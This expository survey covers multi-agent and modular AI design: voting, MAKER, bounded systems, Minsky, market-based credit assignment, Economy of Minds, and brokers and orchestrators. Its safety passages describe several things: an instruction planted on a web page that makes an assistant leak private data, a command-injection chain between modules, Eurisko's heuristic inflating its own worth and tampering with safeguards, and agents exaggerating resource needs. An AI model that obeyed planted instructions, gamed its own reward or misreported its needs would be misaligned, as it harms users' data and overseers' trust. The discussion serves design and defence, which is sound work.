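Voting lowers accuracy on some questions. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) proves that if a particular wrong answer is more likely than the right one, a large enough vote will almost certainly choose wrongly. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, a vote of nine copies is right about 27% of the time, and a vote of 101 copies about 2%. Counting votes in groups can also change the result. If nine workers report through three leads, and each lead passes on only its group's majority verdict, four wrong votes can defeat five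 right ones.

Errors in successive steps can be correlated. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) points out that misclassifying a product can spoil later judgments about its tax rate and exemptions. If such errors are concentrated in the same few hard cases, the number of cases that come out entirely right is higher than the formula for independent steps predicts. Failures in handing work from one part to another can lower that number.

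One alternative to voting is to check answers against outside evidence. *DIANOIA* (2026) recommends this when errors are correlated, and reports that the quality of the evidence limits the gain. Some programming tasks come with complete tests, but many open-ended tasks have no external check.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) is the most striking demonstration of splitting and voting. It uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 (2²⁰ − 1) moves. In earlier tests that the paper cites, leading models usually failed beyond five or six disks.

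Their system, MAKER, makes a new call to a language model for each move. The call receives the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returns the next move and the resulting position. Meyerson and colleagues call these calls "microagents", but none of them has a score to maximize, so they are modules in the sense used here. Ordinary code passes the results along and counts the votes.

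For every move, MAKER keeps sampling answers until one is k votes ahead of all the others. Suppose the model is right with probability p and has only one wrong alternative. Each sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead has a mirror image that ends with the wrong answer k ahead, and the first is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely. The chance that the vote chooses correctly is therefore

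1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

The experiment used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without special training in reasoning, which made mistakes on about 0.22% of the sampled steps. At that rate, requiring a lead of two votes would give less than a 1% chance of solving the whole puzzle, while requiring a lead of three would give about a 99% chance. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer tasks don't need many more votes per step. The steps have to be small, because if each call had to produce a long series of moves, few samples would match exactly, and the cost would grow exponentially with the length of the series.

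MAKER also discards answers that are badly formatted or longer than about 750 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Long answers were often a sign of confusion. Past roughly 700 tokens, the error rate rose to about 10%, compared with around 0.1% for shorter answers.

With a lead of three votes, the system completed every move correctly. Meyerson and colleagues had estimated beforehand what a 95% chance of success would cost with different models:

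| Model | Error rate per step | Lead required | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.6% | 6 | $1,700 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
| o3-mini | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 12 | $71,200 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | none is enough | none |

These projected costs show that the most accurate model isn't necessarily the cheapest to use, and that voting can't correct a model that is always wrong. The researchers chose gpt-4.1-mini over the cheaper gpt-oss-20B because its online service was more reliable.

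The errors were close to independent, which helped the method a great deal. In two runs on the same 10,000 sampled steps, gpt-4.1-mini never got the same step wrong twice. But in the full run, step 10,241 needed 18 votes, and in both published wrong answers for it, the model mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one. A task with many steps like that could make the method fail.

MAKER's biggest limitation is that people had already divided up the task. The prompt contained a strategy that determines every move, and a short conventional program can solve the same puzzle. The researchers chose this puzzle to study carrying out a plan separately from devising one. In a preliminary test, a more general version used models to propose and vote on ways of splitting up multiplication problems. It solved all the problems with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers.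 This is a step towards automatic decomposition, but multiplication is a much simpler task than choosing a research direction. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) presents MAKER as practical support for its theory that splitting and cross-checking can keep errors low over long chains. Neither work shows that every important task can be split this way, so Soares's objection still stands.

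### Bounded multi-agent systems

*Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, a 2026 position paper by Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, updates the case for modular design to cover language models that can act. It recommends building systems from parts with deliberate limits on their data, memory, planning, tools and goals. Interfaces specify what each part accepts and returns, and audit records show what passed between parts. The limits should prevent any one part from gaining enough ability, information and authority to control the rest.

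In one of its examples, about an office assistant, no part that has access to private data and reads untrusted web pages should also be able to send messages outside the company. Otherwise an attacker could plant an instruction on a web page that makes that part send the data out. The wholesaler could apply the same rule to its order forms. The module that reads shopkeepers' comments would be able to output only quantities, and the module that holds customers' addresses would never see a comment. A shopkeeper could still lie about how many crates the shop needs, but an instruction hidden in a comment could do much less harm.

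Hyland and colleagues compare the abilities needed for a task with those needed for harmful behaviour. A general model has to cover many tasks, so it is likely to have the abilities needed for harm as well. Several specialists might cover one task together without any of them having enough ability to do harm. Hyland and colleagues admit that this is a simplification, since limited abilities may become dangerous in combination.

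*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives a formal version of this problem. It constructs two policies, one that only sends messages and one that stops unless it receives a message. Each is safe alone, but together they can be unsafe. In the delivery system, one module might copy customers' comments into a log while another runs any commands it finds there. Each would pass a separate test, but connecting them would let a shopkeeper run commands on the wholesaler's computer. Testing modules one at a time therefore isn't enough, and Hyland and colleagues also call for safeguards for the whole system.

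The paper also acknowledges that specialists can fail in unfamiliar conditions, that a single model may work better when a task depends on keeping everything in one context, and that redundant parts lose much of their value if they share training data or tools. It reports no experiments of its own. According to the paper, the most important open problem is that no theory predicts when a group of bounded parts will outperform one large system on the same budget.

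Unlike CAIS, the proposal emphasizes parts that can plan and respond to incentives. Hyland and colleagues would let a market or a limited orchestrator move resources where they are needed. This would help the delivery modules, whose fixed split of computing time is wrong on the eve of a holiday. But if the forecaster and the planner earned rewards for winning extra resources, they would become agents and have a reason to exaggerate their needs.

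## A society of agents that compete and pay each other

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argued in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that a mind could consist of many processes, which he called agents, that are each too simple to have a mind. Many of his ideas came from trying to make a computer build with children's blocks, using a camera and a robot arm. In one example, agents build a tower that none of them could build alone. An agent called Builder switches on Add, which switches on Find, Get and Put.

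The description so far would also fit a hierarchical program, but Minsky's agents compete for control, and no top level chooses between them. For example, Builder and Wrecker might both work under Play, with Builder adding blocks to a tower that Wrecker keeps trying to knock over. Minsky resolves such conflicts with the principle of non-compromise, which *Glossary of Terms* reproduces from the book. The longer an agent's subordinates stay in conflict, the weaker that agent becomes against its own competitors. Play therefore loses strength until a rival such as Eat or Sleep takes over, and neither Builder nor Wrecker gets control.

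Agents can also influence each other indirectly. *The Society of Mind*, a set of MIT lecture slides (Muco, 2015), uses Minsky's example of three agents called Work, Anger and Sleep. Minsky was getting sleepy while working on a problem and kept himself going by imagining that a rival was about to solve it. In his account, Work couldn't switch off Sleep directly, but it could set off Anger, which could switch it off.

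Some conflicts pass to a different agent. When someone pours water from a wide glass into a tall, thin one, young children usually think there is now more water. Daily Papert's *Papert's Principle* describes how older children might judge the amount correctly. An agent called Appearance answers "more" if the water looks taller and "less" if it looks thinner, but gives no answer if it looks both. The decision then goes to History, which relies on an agent that registers whether the water stayed in its containers. Minsky credited this explanation to his collaborator Seymour Papert, who thought children make such advances partly by reorganizing abilities they already have.

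Minsky didn't think any single method could produce intelligence. Each way of reasoning or representing knowledge works for some problems and gets stuck on others, so a mind needs many of them and a way to switch when one fails. Non-compromise is a crude way to switch, since it takes control away from agents that aren't making progress.

### Whether a mind consists of agents

Minsky meant his theory to explain human minds, and whether it does is still disputed. In *Hierarchical Agency*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit defends a similar view. He studies agents made up of other agents, such as a company and its departments. He uses a test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, which counts something as an agent if attributing beliefs and goals to it helps predict what it will do. A company and its departments usually pass this test, but a crowd in a shopping mall probably doesn't.

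A reader of Kulveit's essay objected that this is a very poor description of a human mind. The reader thought the idea was of little use and much more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. The reader expected it to be a poor description of the first AGIs too, whose components would have different abilities and tendencies but would not be much like agents.

Kulveit bases his case partly on how people handle inner conflict. Some suppress many of their own motives, in what he calls an "internal dictatorship", while he tries to find arrangements that accommodate all his desires. He expects the first AGI to be composite in about the same way as a human mind. He also points out that the whole needn't be more powerful than its parts. For example, a university's tea appreciation society has only a little agency of its own.

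Kulveit's test is whether a model of a person that includes inner agents predicts that person's behaviour better than a model without them. Neither side of the dispute offers such a comparison, and Kulveit says there is no good mathematical theory of agents within agents. But an engineer can build a society of agents whether or not the brain is one, provided the society can learn.

### The credit problem

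Minsky's agents don't quite meet the definition used here, because they have no score or wealth to increase. They win and lose control, but nothing in the scheme so far determines which agents should be stronger next time. Working that out is the credit assignment problem, which Minsky had described in 1961.

Backpropagation can trace an error through a neural network's weights, but it usually can't trace one through a society of separately written programs, because a delivery plan has no derivative with respect to the text of the program that made the forecast. Credit also makes an agent more likely to act again, so a flawed rule for assigning credit will favour agents that are good at collecting it, whether or not they help.

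### Holland's bucket brigade

In the 1980s John Holland, a computer scientist known for his work on genetic algorithms, proposed the bucket brigade, a scheme in which agents assign credit by paying each other. Holland's agents were if-then rules that bid to post messages on a shared board. A winning rule paid its bid to the rules whose messages had allowed it to act. In *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025) trace later market designs back to the bucket brigade.

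Suppose a forecaster, a planner and a dispatcher act in that order, in a simplified version with one winner per step. Each starts with 100 coins and bids a tenth of what it holds at the start of the round. Each pays its bid to the agent before it, except the forecaster, which acts first and pays the system. If the vans deliver on time, the dispatcher receives a reward of 50 coins.

| | Forecaster | Planner | Dispatcher |
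|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth at the start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Round 1: pays its bid | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Round 1: receives the next agent's bid | +10 | +10 | 0 |
| Round 1: reward | 0 | 0 | +50 |
| Wealth after round 1 | 100 | 100 | 140 |
| Round 2: pays its bid | −10 | −10 | −14 |
| Round 2: receives the next agent's bid | +10 | +14 | 0 |
| Round 2: reward | 0 | 0 | +50 |
| Wealth after round 2 | 100 | 104 | 176 |

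After the first round, only the dispatcher is better off. It can then bid 14 instead of 10 in the second round, which gives the planner a profit of 4. In the third round, the planner bids 10.4, which gives the forecaster its first profit, 0.4. The value of a successful delivery moves back one agent per round, even though no one has calculated how much the forecast contributed.

If every delivery succeeds, all three holdings approach 500 and all three bids approach 50, the full value of the reward. The dispatcher gets halfway to 500 in 7 rounds, but the forecaster needs 27, so a long chain could learn very slowly. Losses also pass back through the chain one agent at a time. If the planner starts producing poor routes, the dispatcher first loses its reward and then bids less, and the planner's income falls only after that.

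### How agents can take credit they didn't earn

The bucket brigade pays agents for their place in the chain, whether or not they help. In Holland's full system, several rules can win at the same step. Suppose a useless rule copies the planner's message, and the system splits the dispatcher's payment of 14 between them. The planner then receives 7 for work it paid 10 to do, so it could go broke even though it produces good routes.

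A worse failure occurred in Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed at Stanford around 1980. Eurisko searched for new concepts and for new heuristics (rules of thumb for finding more of them), and gave each a numerical "worth". Lenat wrote in a 1983 article that one of the first heuristics Eurisko created soon reached a worth of 999, nearly the maximum. He and his colleagues couldn't see what was so good about it until they watched it run and found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the system made a valuable conjecture.

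Eurisko generated many variations and kept the ones with high worth, so a variation that raised its own worth directly was likely to survive, without any outside attack or intent to cheat. Lenat found this kind of trick hard to prevent because heuristics could modify any part of the program, including safeguards. He eventually put a small amount of code where they couldn't change it.

Eurisko also gave a heuristic credit without taking any from the others, so when the impostor added its name, no other heuristic had an incentive to block it. In a bucket brigade, credit is a payment that someone has to make.

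### Baum's Hayek machine

In the late 1990s Eric Baum, a computer scientist at the NEC Research Institute, built a market of programs with stricter rules. He named it the Hayek machine after the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that prices let people use knowledge no central planner could collect. Its agents trade only the right to act on the world and collect any reward. At each step the owner sells this right to the highest bidder, who acts, keeps any reward that follows and then sells the right to the next agent. As Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh recount, Jürgen Schmidhuber had already required that payments neither create nor destroy credit, and Baum added strict property rights.

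If money isn't conserved, agents can get rich without doing anything useful. Suppose the system credits a seller with the winning bid but doesn't charge the buyer. One agent could load a van and another unload it, over and over, and both would get richer while the shops got nothing. If money is conserved, one agent's gain in such a trade is the other's loss, so the pair can only get richer together by bringing in money from outside.

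Property rights tie an agent's reward to its own contribution. If all the agents active on a successful day shared the reward, one that contributed nothing would earn as much as a useful one, like the heuristic that added its name to other heuristics' discoveries. Agents would also have little reason to leave the work in good order for the next one. When an agent owns the right to act and can sell it, it gets a higher price for leaving the work in a better state. Baum thought that earlier systems had trouble forming long chains of cooperating agents partly because they broke these rules.

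Baum tested the machine on Blocks World. In his version, the agents had to copy a stack of coloured blocks by moving other blocks one at a time between three stacks, and then declare the job finished. In 1999 Baum reported that the machine could learn to solve problems of any size if he gave it simple features of the problem and rewards for partial progress. The following year, Baum and Igor Durdanovic started a market from random computer code. It learned to solve almost all random problems with stacks of 200 blocks, while the other learning methods they tried failed beyond 8. The market also learned to unscramble about half of a Rubik's cube.

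Blocks World suits the method because the same few moves work at every height, so a small set of useful agents can solve problems of any size. The Rubik's cube has much less of that repetition, which may be why the market only partly solved it.

Later research strengthened the theory. According to Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, a version with Vickrey auctions, in which the winner pays only the second-highest bid, has an equilibrium that produces the best possible overall policy. But neural networks had overtaken market designs by then, probably in part because backpropagation gives every weight a precise correction after each example, while a market improves only as agents get richer or go broke.

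Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also show that the two methods are related. In a settled market, an agent should offer for a small extra amount of input

(extra output per unit of input) × (price of that output).

If one more unit of computing time lets the forecaster prevent two missed orders, and preventing each one is worth 3 coins, the unit is worth 6 coins to the forecaster. Applying this rule backward through a chain of agents multiplies the same kinds of terms as backpropagation. In their proposed design, agents would trade many separate goods instead of one right to control everything. However, they assume a method for finding the prices and acknowledge that calculating them is often intractable.

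### Economy of Minds

In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Baum's design with language models. All the agents in a society use the same model, whose weights don't change. Each agent consists of two prompts, a fixed bid and some wealth. One prompt tells the model when the agent should wake up, and the other tells it what to do.

At each step, every agent checks whether the current situation fits its wake-up prompt. The highest bidder among those that wake up acts, and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. If b is the winner's bid and r is any reward it earns, the two agents' wealth changes as follows:

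- winner: W → W − b + r
- previous actor: W → W + b

The first winner pays the house, as the forecaster did in the bucket brigade. Agents also pay occasional rent between tasks, so an agent that never acts eventually runs out of money. The software removes bankrupt agents and replaces some of them with corrected versions, after a language model rewrites their prompts to fix whatever went wrong. Other newcomers are slightly altered copies of the richest agent. Qi and colleagues call these two processes exploration and exploitation.

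A newcomer's bid is fixed the first time it wakes up, at slightly more than the best competing bid, so every newcomer gets at least one turn. An agent that bids more than its work brings in goes broke, while one that bids less gets rich, and its altered copies enter the market with slightly higher bids. The researchers also tried letting the language model choose bids, giving every agent the same bid, and making bids proportional to wealth. Fixed bids worked best, which fits Baum's earlier finding that adjustable bids can cause speculative bubbles.

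After training, the researchers freeze the society. The auction still chooses who acts, but no more money changes hands.

### The five tasks and their results

Each task limits what the individual agents can do. On competition mathematics problems, a planner, an executor and a verifier can each write only about 128 tokens on average. In financial research, each agent has just one of the four tools for finding and reading company filings. The science agents specialize in background literature, planning, working out answers or checking them. In chip design, the society looks for efficient ways to run 24 parts of an image-recognition network on specialized hardware. In Cloudcast, it tries to make data transfers between cloud regions cheaper by editing the program that sends the data.

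The researchers compared these societies with several alternatives. ReAct is a single agent with the same model and all the tools. GEA's agents also have all the tools and improve by sharing experience. In the debate method, limited agents discuss a problem without a market. OpenEvolve improves computer code through repeated mutation, and DOSA is a conventional method for optimizing chip designs.

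| Task | Economy of Minds | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B (% correct) | 15.9 before training; 57.0 after, in the best run | Single agent 51.9 |
| Financial research (% correct) | 45 before training, 60 after | ReAct 45, GEA 50, debate 50 |
| Scientific research (% correct) | 8.5 on average, 20 at best | GEA 1.8 on average, 5 at best |
| Chip design (energy × delay, lower is better) | 39.3 | ReAct 43.1, DOSA 80.2 |
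| Cloudcast (cost, lower is better) | 673 on average, 657 at best | OpenEvolve 930, repeated attempts by a team without a market 999 |

The mathematics result is weaker than it looks, because the market seems mostly to have made up for a handicap that the researchers had imposed. The average after training was 43.9%, well below the single agent's 51.9%, a published score that the researchers did not measure themselves. With a different small model, Gemma-2-9B, the society rose from 4.2% to 45.1%, less than a point above the single agent.

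The finance and science tests have only 20 tasks each, so one more correct answer adds five points. The standard error of a score near 50% is about 11 points, which is larger than the society's 10-point lead over debate and GEA in finance. In science, the society's best score of 20% means four correct answers, against one for GEA, and it is the highest score among several versions saved during training.

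Chip design and Cloudcast provide better evidence. The society's chip designs scored about 9% better than the single agent's. The society also kept rediscovering a known way to reduce memory traffic that wasn't in its prompts. It did far better than DOSA on some parts of the network, though worse on at least one. In Cloudcast, its average cost was 28% lower than OpenEvolve's, after 30 rounds instead of 300. But a round could include as many as 22 actions, so the numbers of rounds don't show which method used less computing. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) reports that the team still plans to compare societies with single models on equal computing budgets.

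### Whether the market made the difference

Qi and colleagues credit the gains to the economic rules as a whole, and tested this by removing parts of the system. In finance, the full society averaged 52.5%. The average fell to 48.0% without the auction, 33.5% without exploitation, and 26.0% without exploration. Exploitation and exploration are the system's two ways of rewriting prompts, so these results suggest that much of the improvement came from rewriting. The market may still matter, because payments influence which prompts the system rewrites.

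In mathematics, raising the rent tenfold lowered the average from 43.9% to 41.8%. Cutting rewards to a fifth lowered it to 39.0%, and quadrupling them lowered it to 40.9%. The order of the training problems may matter more. A society that started with easy problems reached about 57%, while one that started with hard problems reached about 47%.

Prompts also changed considerably within individual societies. In the science task, descendants of one executor took part in nine of the eleven successful episodes during training. The executor's original prompt had four general instructions, such as keeping track of signs and units. Five generations later the prompt had eight, and the executor had taken over much of the verifier's job, because it was now told to check the number of equations against the number of unknowns and to substitute the answer back into the original equations.

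The society's working methods changed as a result. An early physics problem took ten steps and used all five roles, with the verifier checking the executor's work three times. A later problem about purifying proteins took three steps, one each by a planner, an executor and an answering agent. Verifiers were still in the population, but none was activated. The project's web page, also titled *Economy of Minds*, shows a similar change on a mathematics problem, where early chains of agents were long and disorganized and later ones were shorter. By contrast, the Cloudcast agents learned to run checks that used few resources before taking actions that used many, and their chains got shorter only when the program needed little work.

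This is a form of learning, and no person or coordinating model assigned the credit. But in the science task, it moved the society partway back towards a single capable worker. The finance society stayed more divided. When the researchers added an agent with all four tools, it multiplied briefly, then fell back to one copy while the number of specialists grew.

### What the theorems assume

Qi and colleagues also offer mathematical reasons to expect such markets to work. Consider a situation that keeps coming up. Let V* be the expected payoff of the best possible agent for it, β the highest bid that survives there in the long run, and ε the largest premium that a newcomer adds to its bid. Under their assumptions,

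V* − ε ≤ β ≤ V*.

An agent that bids more than V* loses money on average and eventually goes broke. If the surviving bids are more than ε below V*, a good newcomer can outbid them and still make a profit. It might go broke through bad luck, but if such newcomers keep arriving, one will eventually survive. The price of acting therefore ends up close to its true value.

The proof assumes that the process that creates new agents always has some chance of producing a nearly ideal one. This is a large assumption, because producing such agents is much of the difficulty in building general intelligence. The proof also assumes that payoffs don't drift over time, but an agent's payoff includes the next agent's bid, which can change whenever the population does.

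Another theorem shows that if every auction picks an agent whose choice is within ε of the best available, a task with H steps loses at most Hε. With ten steps and an error of at most 0.02 at each, the total loss is at most 0.2. A further result shows that the average difference between the market and an all-knowing coordinator shrinks to zero if bids become accurate in every situation. The experiments can't fully meet that condition, because each agent makes the same bid whether its turn is worth a lot or a little.

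Similarly, the bucket brigade gives earlier agents the right credit if the next agent's bid equals the expected value of the remaining work, but not otherwise. Standard reinforcement learning works in much the same way, estimating the value of a position from the value of the next one. Bankruptcy eventually removes an agent that always bids more than its work is worth, but it may not remove a group whose members support each other.

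Economy of Minds makes a reasonable case that limited agents can learn to divide up work by paying each other, but it provides little evidence about general intelligence. Each society trained on one kind of task, and people defined the reward, starting roles, tools and market rules. John reports that the societies had only 10 to 17 agents. One society did reuse the executor's methods across sciences, from cosmology to protein purification, but all the problems came from one benchmark. Because the model's weights never change, a society can get better at using the model's abilities but can't acquire one that the model lacks. Qi and colleagues call this a key limitation and suggest training the weights as well.

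### Agoric computing

In *Markets and Computation* (1988), Mark Miller and Eric Drexler proposed that markets could coordinate ordinary software throughout a computer or a network. They called this agoric computing, after the Greek word for a marketplace. The owners of processors and storage would charge programs for using them. Each program would pass on its costs to the programs it served, perhaps adding a royalty for its author, until a human user paid the bill.

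Miller and Drexler saw this as the next step in a change that programmers had already begun. Early programs could alter each other's data, which caused bugs. Object-oriented programming prevented this by giving each part private data that other parts couldn't access directly, which they compared to property rights. But the operating system still allocated processor time and memory by fixed general rules that didn't account for which job mattered most that day.

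Prices could supply that information, as they did when the planner bought computing time from the forecaster. Each program only has to sell its output for more than its inputs cost, which doesn't require any information about why a buyer needs the output quickly.

Miller and Drexler expected programs to form "firms", with central direction inside each firm and trade between them. They drew on the economist Ronald Coase, who had asked in 1937 why companies exist if markets work so well. Part of his answer was that trading has its own costs, such as finding a seller, negotiating and keeping accounts. For very small computing jobs, even accounting would cost more than it saved. Medium-sized jobs might justify accounting but not negotiation, and only large ones would justify a full market.

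Markets between programs mostly never came into use. One likely reason is that the programs in a company usually have no conflicting interests. The same people can write the forecaster and the planner and decide how much computing time each gets. Computing is also cheap compared with programmers' time, so it rarely makes sense to spend a week writing bidding software to save a few dollars of processor time. Programs that handle money also need better security than most software had. Prices can also create waste. If one program holds the only copy of a useful table, it can overcharge, and other programs will keep their own copies to avoid paying. Programmers can usually fix that by merging the programs. These explanations are made in hindsight, and it's hard to say how much each mattered.

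Markets did spread at the larger scale where Miller and Drexler expected them to be worthwhile. Cloud companies rent out computing by the second, and automatic auctions choose which advertisement appears on a web page. But most programs that a cloud customer runs on rented machines don't pay each other.

Language-model agents may change this calculation, because a model call takes far more computation than an ordinary software instruction, so the accounting adds relatively little. Choosing who acts can still take many model calls. In Economy of Minds, every agent uses a language model at each step to decide whether to wake up. For the protein problem, with 14 agents and three steps, that comes to about 42 checks to choose three actions.

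## A central broker: what it does and how it performs in tests

A central broker could have chosen the three actions for the protein problem by making three decisions instead of running about 42 checks. To choose well, a broker has to know something about both the task and the agents, and brokers differ in how they get that knowledge.

### The blackboard and its scheduler

Hearsay-II, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built in the 1970s to understand spoken requests, is the classic example of a blackboard system. Its parts, called knowledge sources, communicated by reading from and writing to a shared workspace, the blackboard, instead of sending each other messages. The blackboard held guesses about the recording at several levels, from short stretches of sound to words and whole phrases. As *ARIADNE* (2026) explains, such a workspace gradually accumulates hypotheses, constraints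 and partial results that every part can use.

Hearsay-II worked in a loop:

1. A knowledge source adds or changes a hypothesis, such as the guess that a stretch of sound is the word "about".
2. The system finds the knowledge sources that could use this change and adds their possible next steps to a list.
3. A scheduler scores each step by how credible the hypotheses behind it are and how much it is likely to help.
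4. The step with the highest score runs and changes the blackboard, and the loop starts again.

The loop allowed reasoning in both directions. Clear words could suggest a phrase, and the phrase could then suggest a word that was unclear in the recording.

The scheduler required a rough estimate of what each knowledge source could contribute, but no information about how the source worked. It rarely had to settle disagreements, since competing hypotheses could stay on the blackboard until the evidence favoured one. The knowledge sources had no rewards, so Hearsay-II was strictly a set of modules with a scheduler. The same loop could also work with agents that have rewards.

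Hearsay-II could handle a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. Another Carnegie Mellon system, Harpy, did better in the final tests in 1976 by combining words, pronunciations and grammar in a single network. Later speech recognizers mostly followed Harpy in searching one combined model, and neural networks eventually replaced those models.

Some researchers have revived the blackboard for language models. In *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025), a language model selects which agents act. Each selected agent receives the whole blackboard in its prompt and adds its output to it, so agents don't need their own memories, but every contribution makes the next prompt longer. Kim and colleagues caution that classical blackboards assumed structured messages, which makes them hard to apply directly to agents that write ordinary language.

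### The contract net

The computer scientist Reid Smith published the contract net in 1980 as a way for networked computers to share out work. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, describes it in four steps, which the wholesaler's system could follow like this:

1. **Announce.** A manager tells several planners that it needs routes by six in the morning and can spend 50 units of computing time.
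2. **Bid.** One planner offers a quick plan for 40 units, and another offers a thorough plan for 70.
3. **Award.** The manager rejects the second bid because it is over budget and gives the job to the first planner.
4. **Report.** The planner sends back the routes, or a message that it has failed.

The manager has to know what the job requires and how to compare bids, but it doesn't have to track how busy each planner is, because the planners account for that when they bid. A planner that wins a job can also divide it and announce the pieces, and so become a manager itself. The contract net therefore has a central broker only if one manager handles all the announcements.

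Awarding jobs one at a time can waste resources. In this example, the manager has only 50 units left because it spent the rest on a fine forecast. If a thorough plan would have saved more money, the manager finds out too late. It could collect bids for every job before awarding any, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten jobs with three bids each have 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible combinations.

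Smith designed the contract net for machines that cooperate. Planners that profit from winning jobs, however, have a reason to promise more than they can deliver, so the manager would also need data on how reliable their past bids were.

### The language-model orchestrator

After an orchestrator splits a task among its workers, it reads their results and decides whether to assign more work or answer the user. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of migrating a large codebase. The orchestrator identifies the affected packages, has workers check them for compatibility, and combines the findings into an ordered plan. It also keeps the record of the whole task. Because it receives all the results, it can check for conflicts and missing work.

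Kim and colleagues explain that designers choose whether an orchestrator can override its workers, how it combines their outputs, whether its memory lasts from one round to the next, and when it stops.

An orchestrator needs more information than either of the older brokers. It has to interpret the request, keep track of what each worker can do and what has happened so far, and have enough knowledge of the subject to evaluate the results. Routing alone can be much easier. *OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested several routers on 26 cases, ten of which had missing or misleading labels. A router that relied on keywords and labels got all ten wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a simple text-matching program that used the task descriptions both got all ten right. The researchers designed the ten cases to defeat keyword routing, so the test doesn't measure how often such cases occur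 in practice.

The three kinds of broker hold different combinations of the five jobs:

| Job | Blackboard scheduler | Contract-net manager | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route work | Yes | Yes, using bids | Yes |
| Allocate resources | Yes, mainly computing time | For the jobs it awards | Often |
| Assign credit | No | No | Rarely |
| Settle conflicts | Rarely | Only between bidders | Yes, when results disagree |
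| Enforce rules | No | Only the terms of a job | Sometimes |

These systems mostly lack credit assignment, probably because their workers usually don't learn from one task to the next. An orchestrator can stop using a worker that does badly, but this is a crude form of credit assignment.

### Why firms replace markets

The main argument for a broker is that it has information about the whole task. For example, it can compare the forecaster's estimate of how uncertain demand is with the planner's estimate of how much a better route would save. It can also detect when two workers are doing the same job, and check workers' results before anyone acts on them.

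Ronald Coase's *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) adds an economic reason. A firm avoids some of the costs of trading by replacing many contracts with one, in which an employee agrees to take direction, within limits, in return for a wage. Coase expected a firm to grow until organizing one more transaction internally cost as much as carrying it out on the market. Direction gets more expensive as a firm grows, partly because managers make more mistakes about where to use its resources.

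The amount of bargaining can rise quickly with the number of agents. If each of n agents negotiates with every other, there are n(n − 1)/2 relationships, but if they all deal with a broker, there are only n. Ten agents would have 45 relationships without a broker and 10 with one. The broker has to handle all ten, so this helps only as long as it can keep up.

In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Gwern Branwen applies Coase's question to learning systems. He points out that a market can compare offers, but someone still has to work out what to offer. A cleaning contractor, for example, doesn't set its janitors' schedules by auction. He also argues that computers have weakened one traditional objection to central planning. Soviet planners couldn't calculate the best use of millions of resources, but companies now routinely solve planning problems of that size.

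Gwern describes firms, brains and many AI systems as having two levels of learning. The inner level plans quickly using detailed information, but it may be pursuing the wrong goal. The outer level responds to real outcomes, though slowly and wastefully. For a firm, the outer level is bankruptcy, which provides a single bit of feedback on perhaps billions of decisions and so does almost nothing to show which ones were wrong.

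On this view, a broker could manage the wholesaler's resources from hour to hour, and the company could decide whether to keep that broker based on actual costs and missed orders. Such selection might work better for software than for firms because, as Gwern notes, a successful company can't reliably copy itself, while a successful program can be copied exactly. But the outer level acts only after a broker has done damage, and it can't correct a broker that nobody can replace.

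### Single agents and teams on the same tasks

Most direct comparisons of these designs use short tasks, an honest coordinator, and workers with no interests of their own. These comparisons measure how well a team works and how it copes with accidental errors, so they provide much more evidence about fragility than about corruptibility.

The largest comparison is by Kim and colleagues, whose revised results cover 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. All arrangements had the same tools and prompts and a comparable computing budget. The table gives the average percentage of tasks that each arrangement completed.

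| Task | One agent | Independent agents | Agents under an orchestrator | Agents that all talk to one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 55 | 63 | 61 |
| Office work | 63 | 56 | 62 | 66 |
| Web research | 32 | 21 | 32 | 35 |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57 | 17 | 28 | 33 |
| Fixing software | 52 | 44 | 51 | 49 |
| Command-line work | 34 | 35 | 28 | 28 to 35 |

Averaged over the six sets, a single agent completed 45.5% of tasks, agents under an orchestrator 44.0%, and independent agents about 38%. Results varied widely between sets. In financial analysis, one worker could look at news and regulation while others studied company filings and operations, and the orchestrator then combined their findings. The Minecraft tasks were mostly sequences of dependent steps. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the wall. An orchestrated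 team had one agent look up the recipe and another check the inventory, which everyone could already see, so only the third agent did necessary work.

Kim and colleagues found that teams of agents rarely helped when a single agent already succeeded on more than about 45% of the tasks. This was their most robust result. The newest models they tested were from 2025, but if the result holds for newer ones, orchestrators will become less useful on these tasks as single models improve. The software and command-line sets had only 20 tasks each, so individual scores on them could be off by about 20 points.

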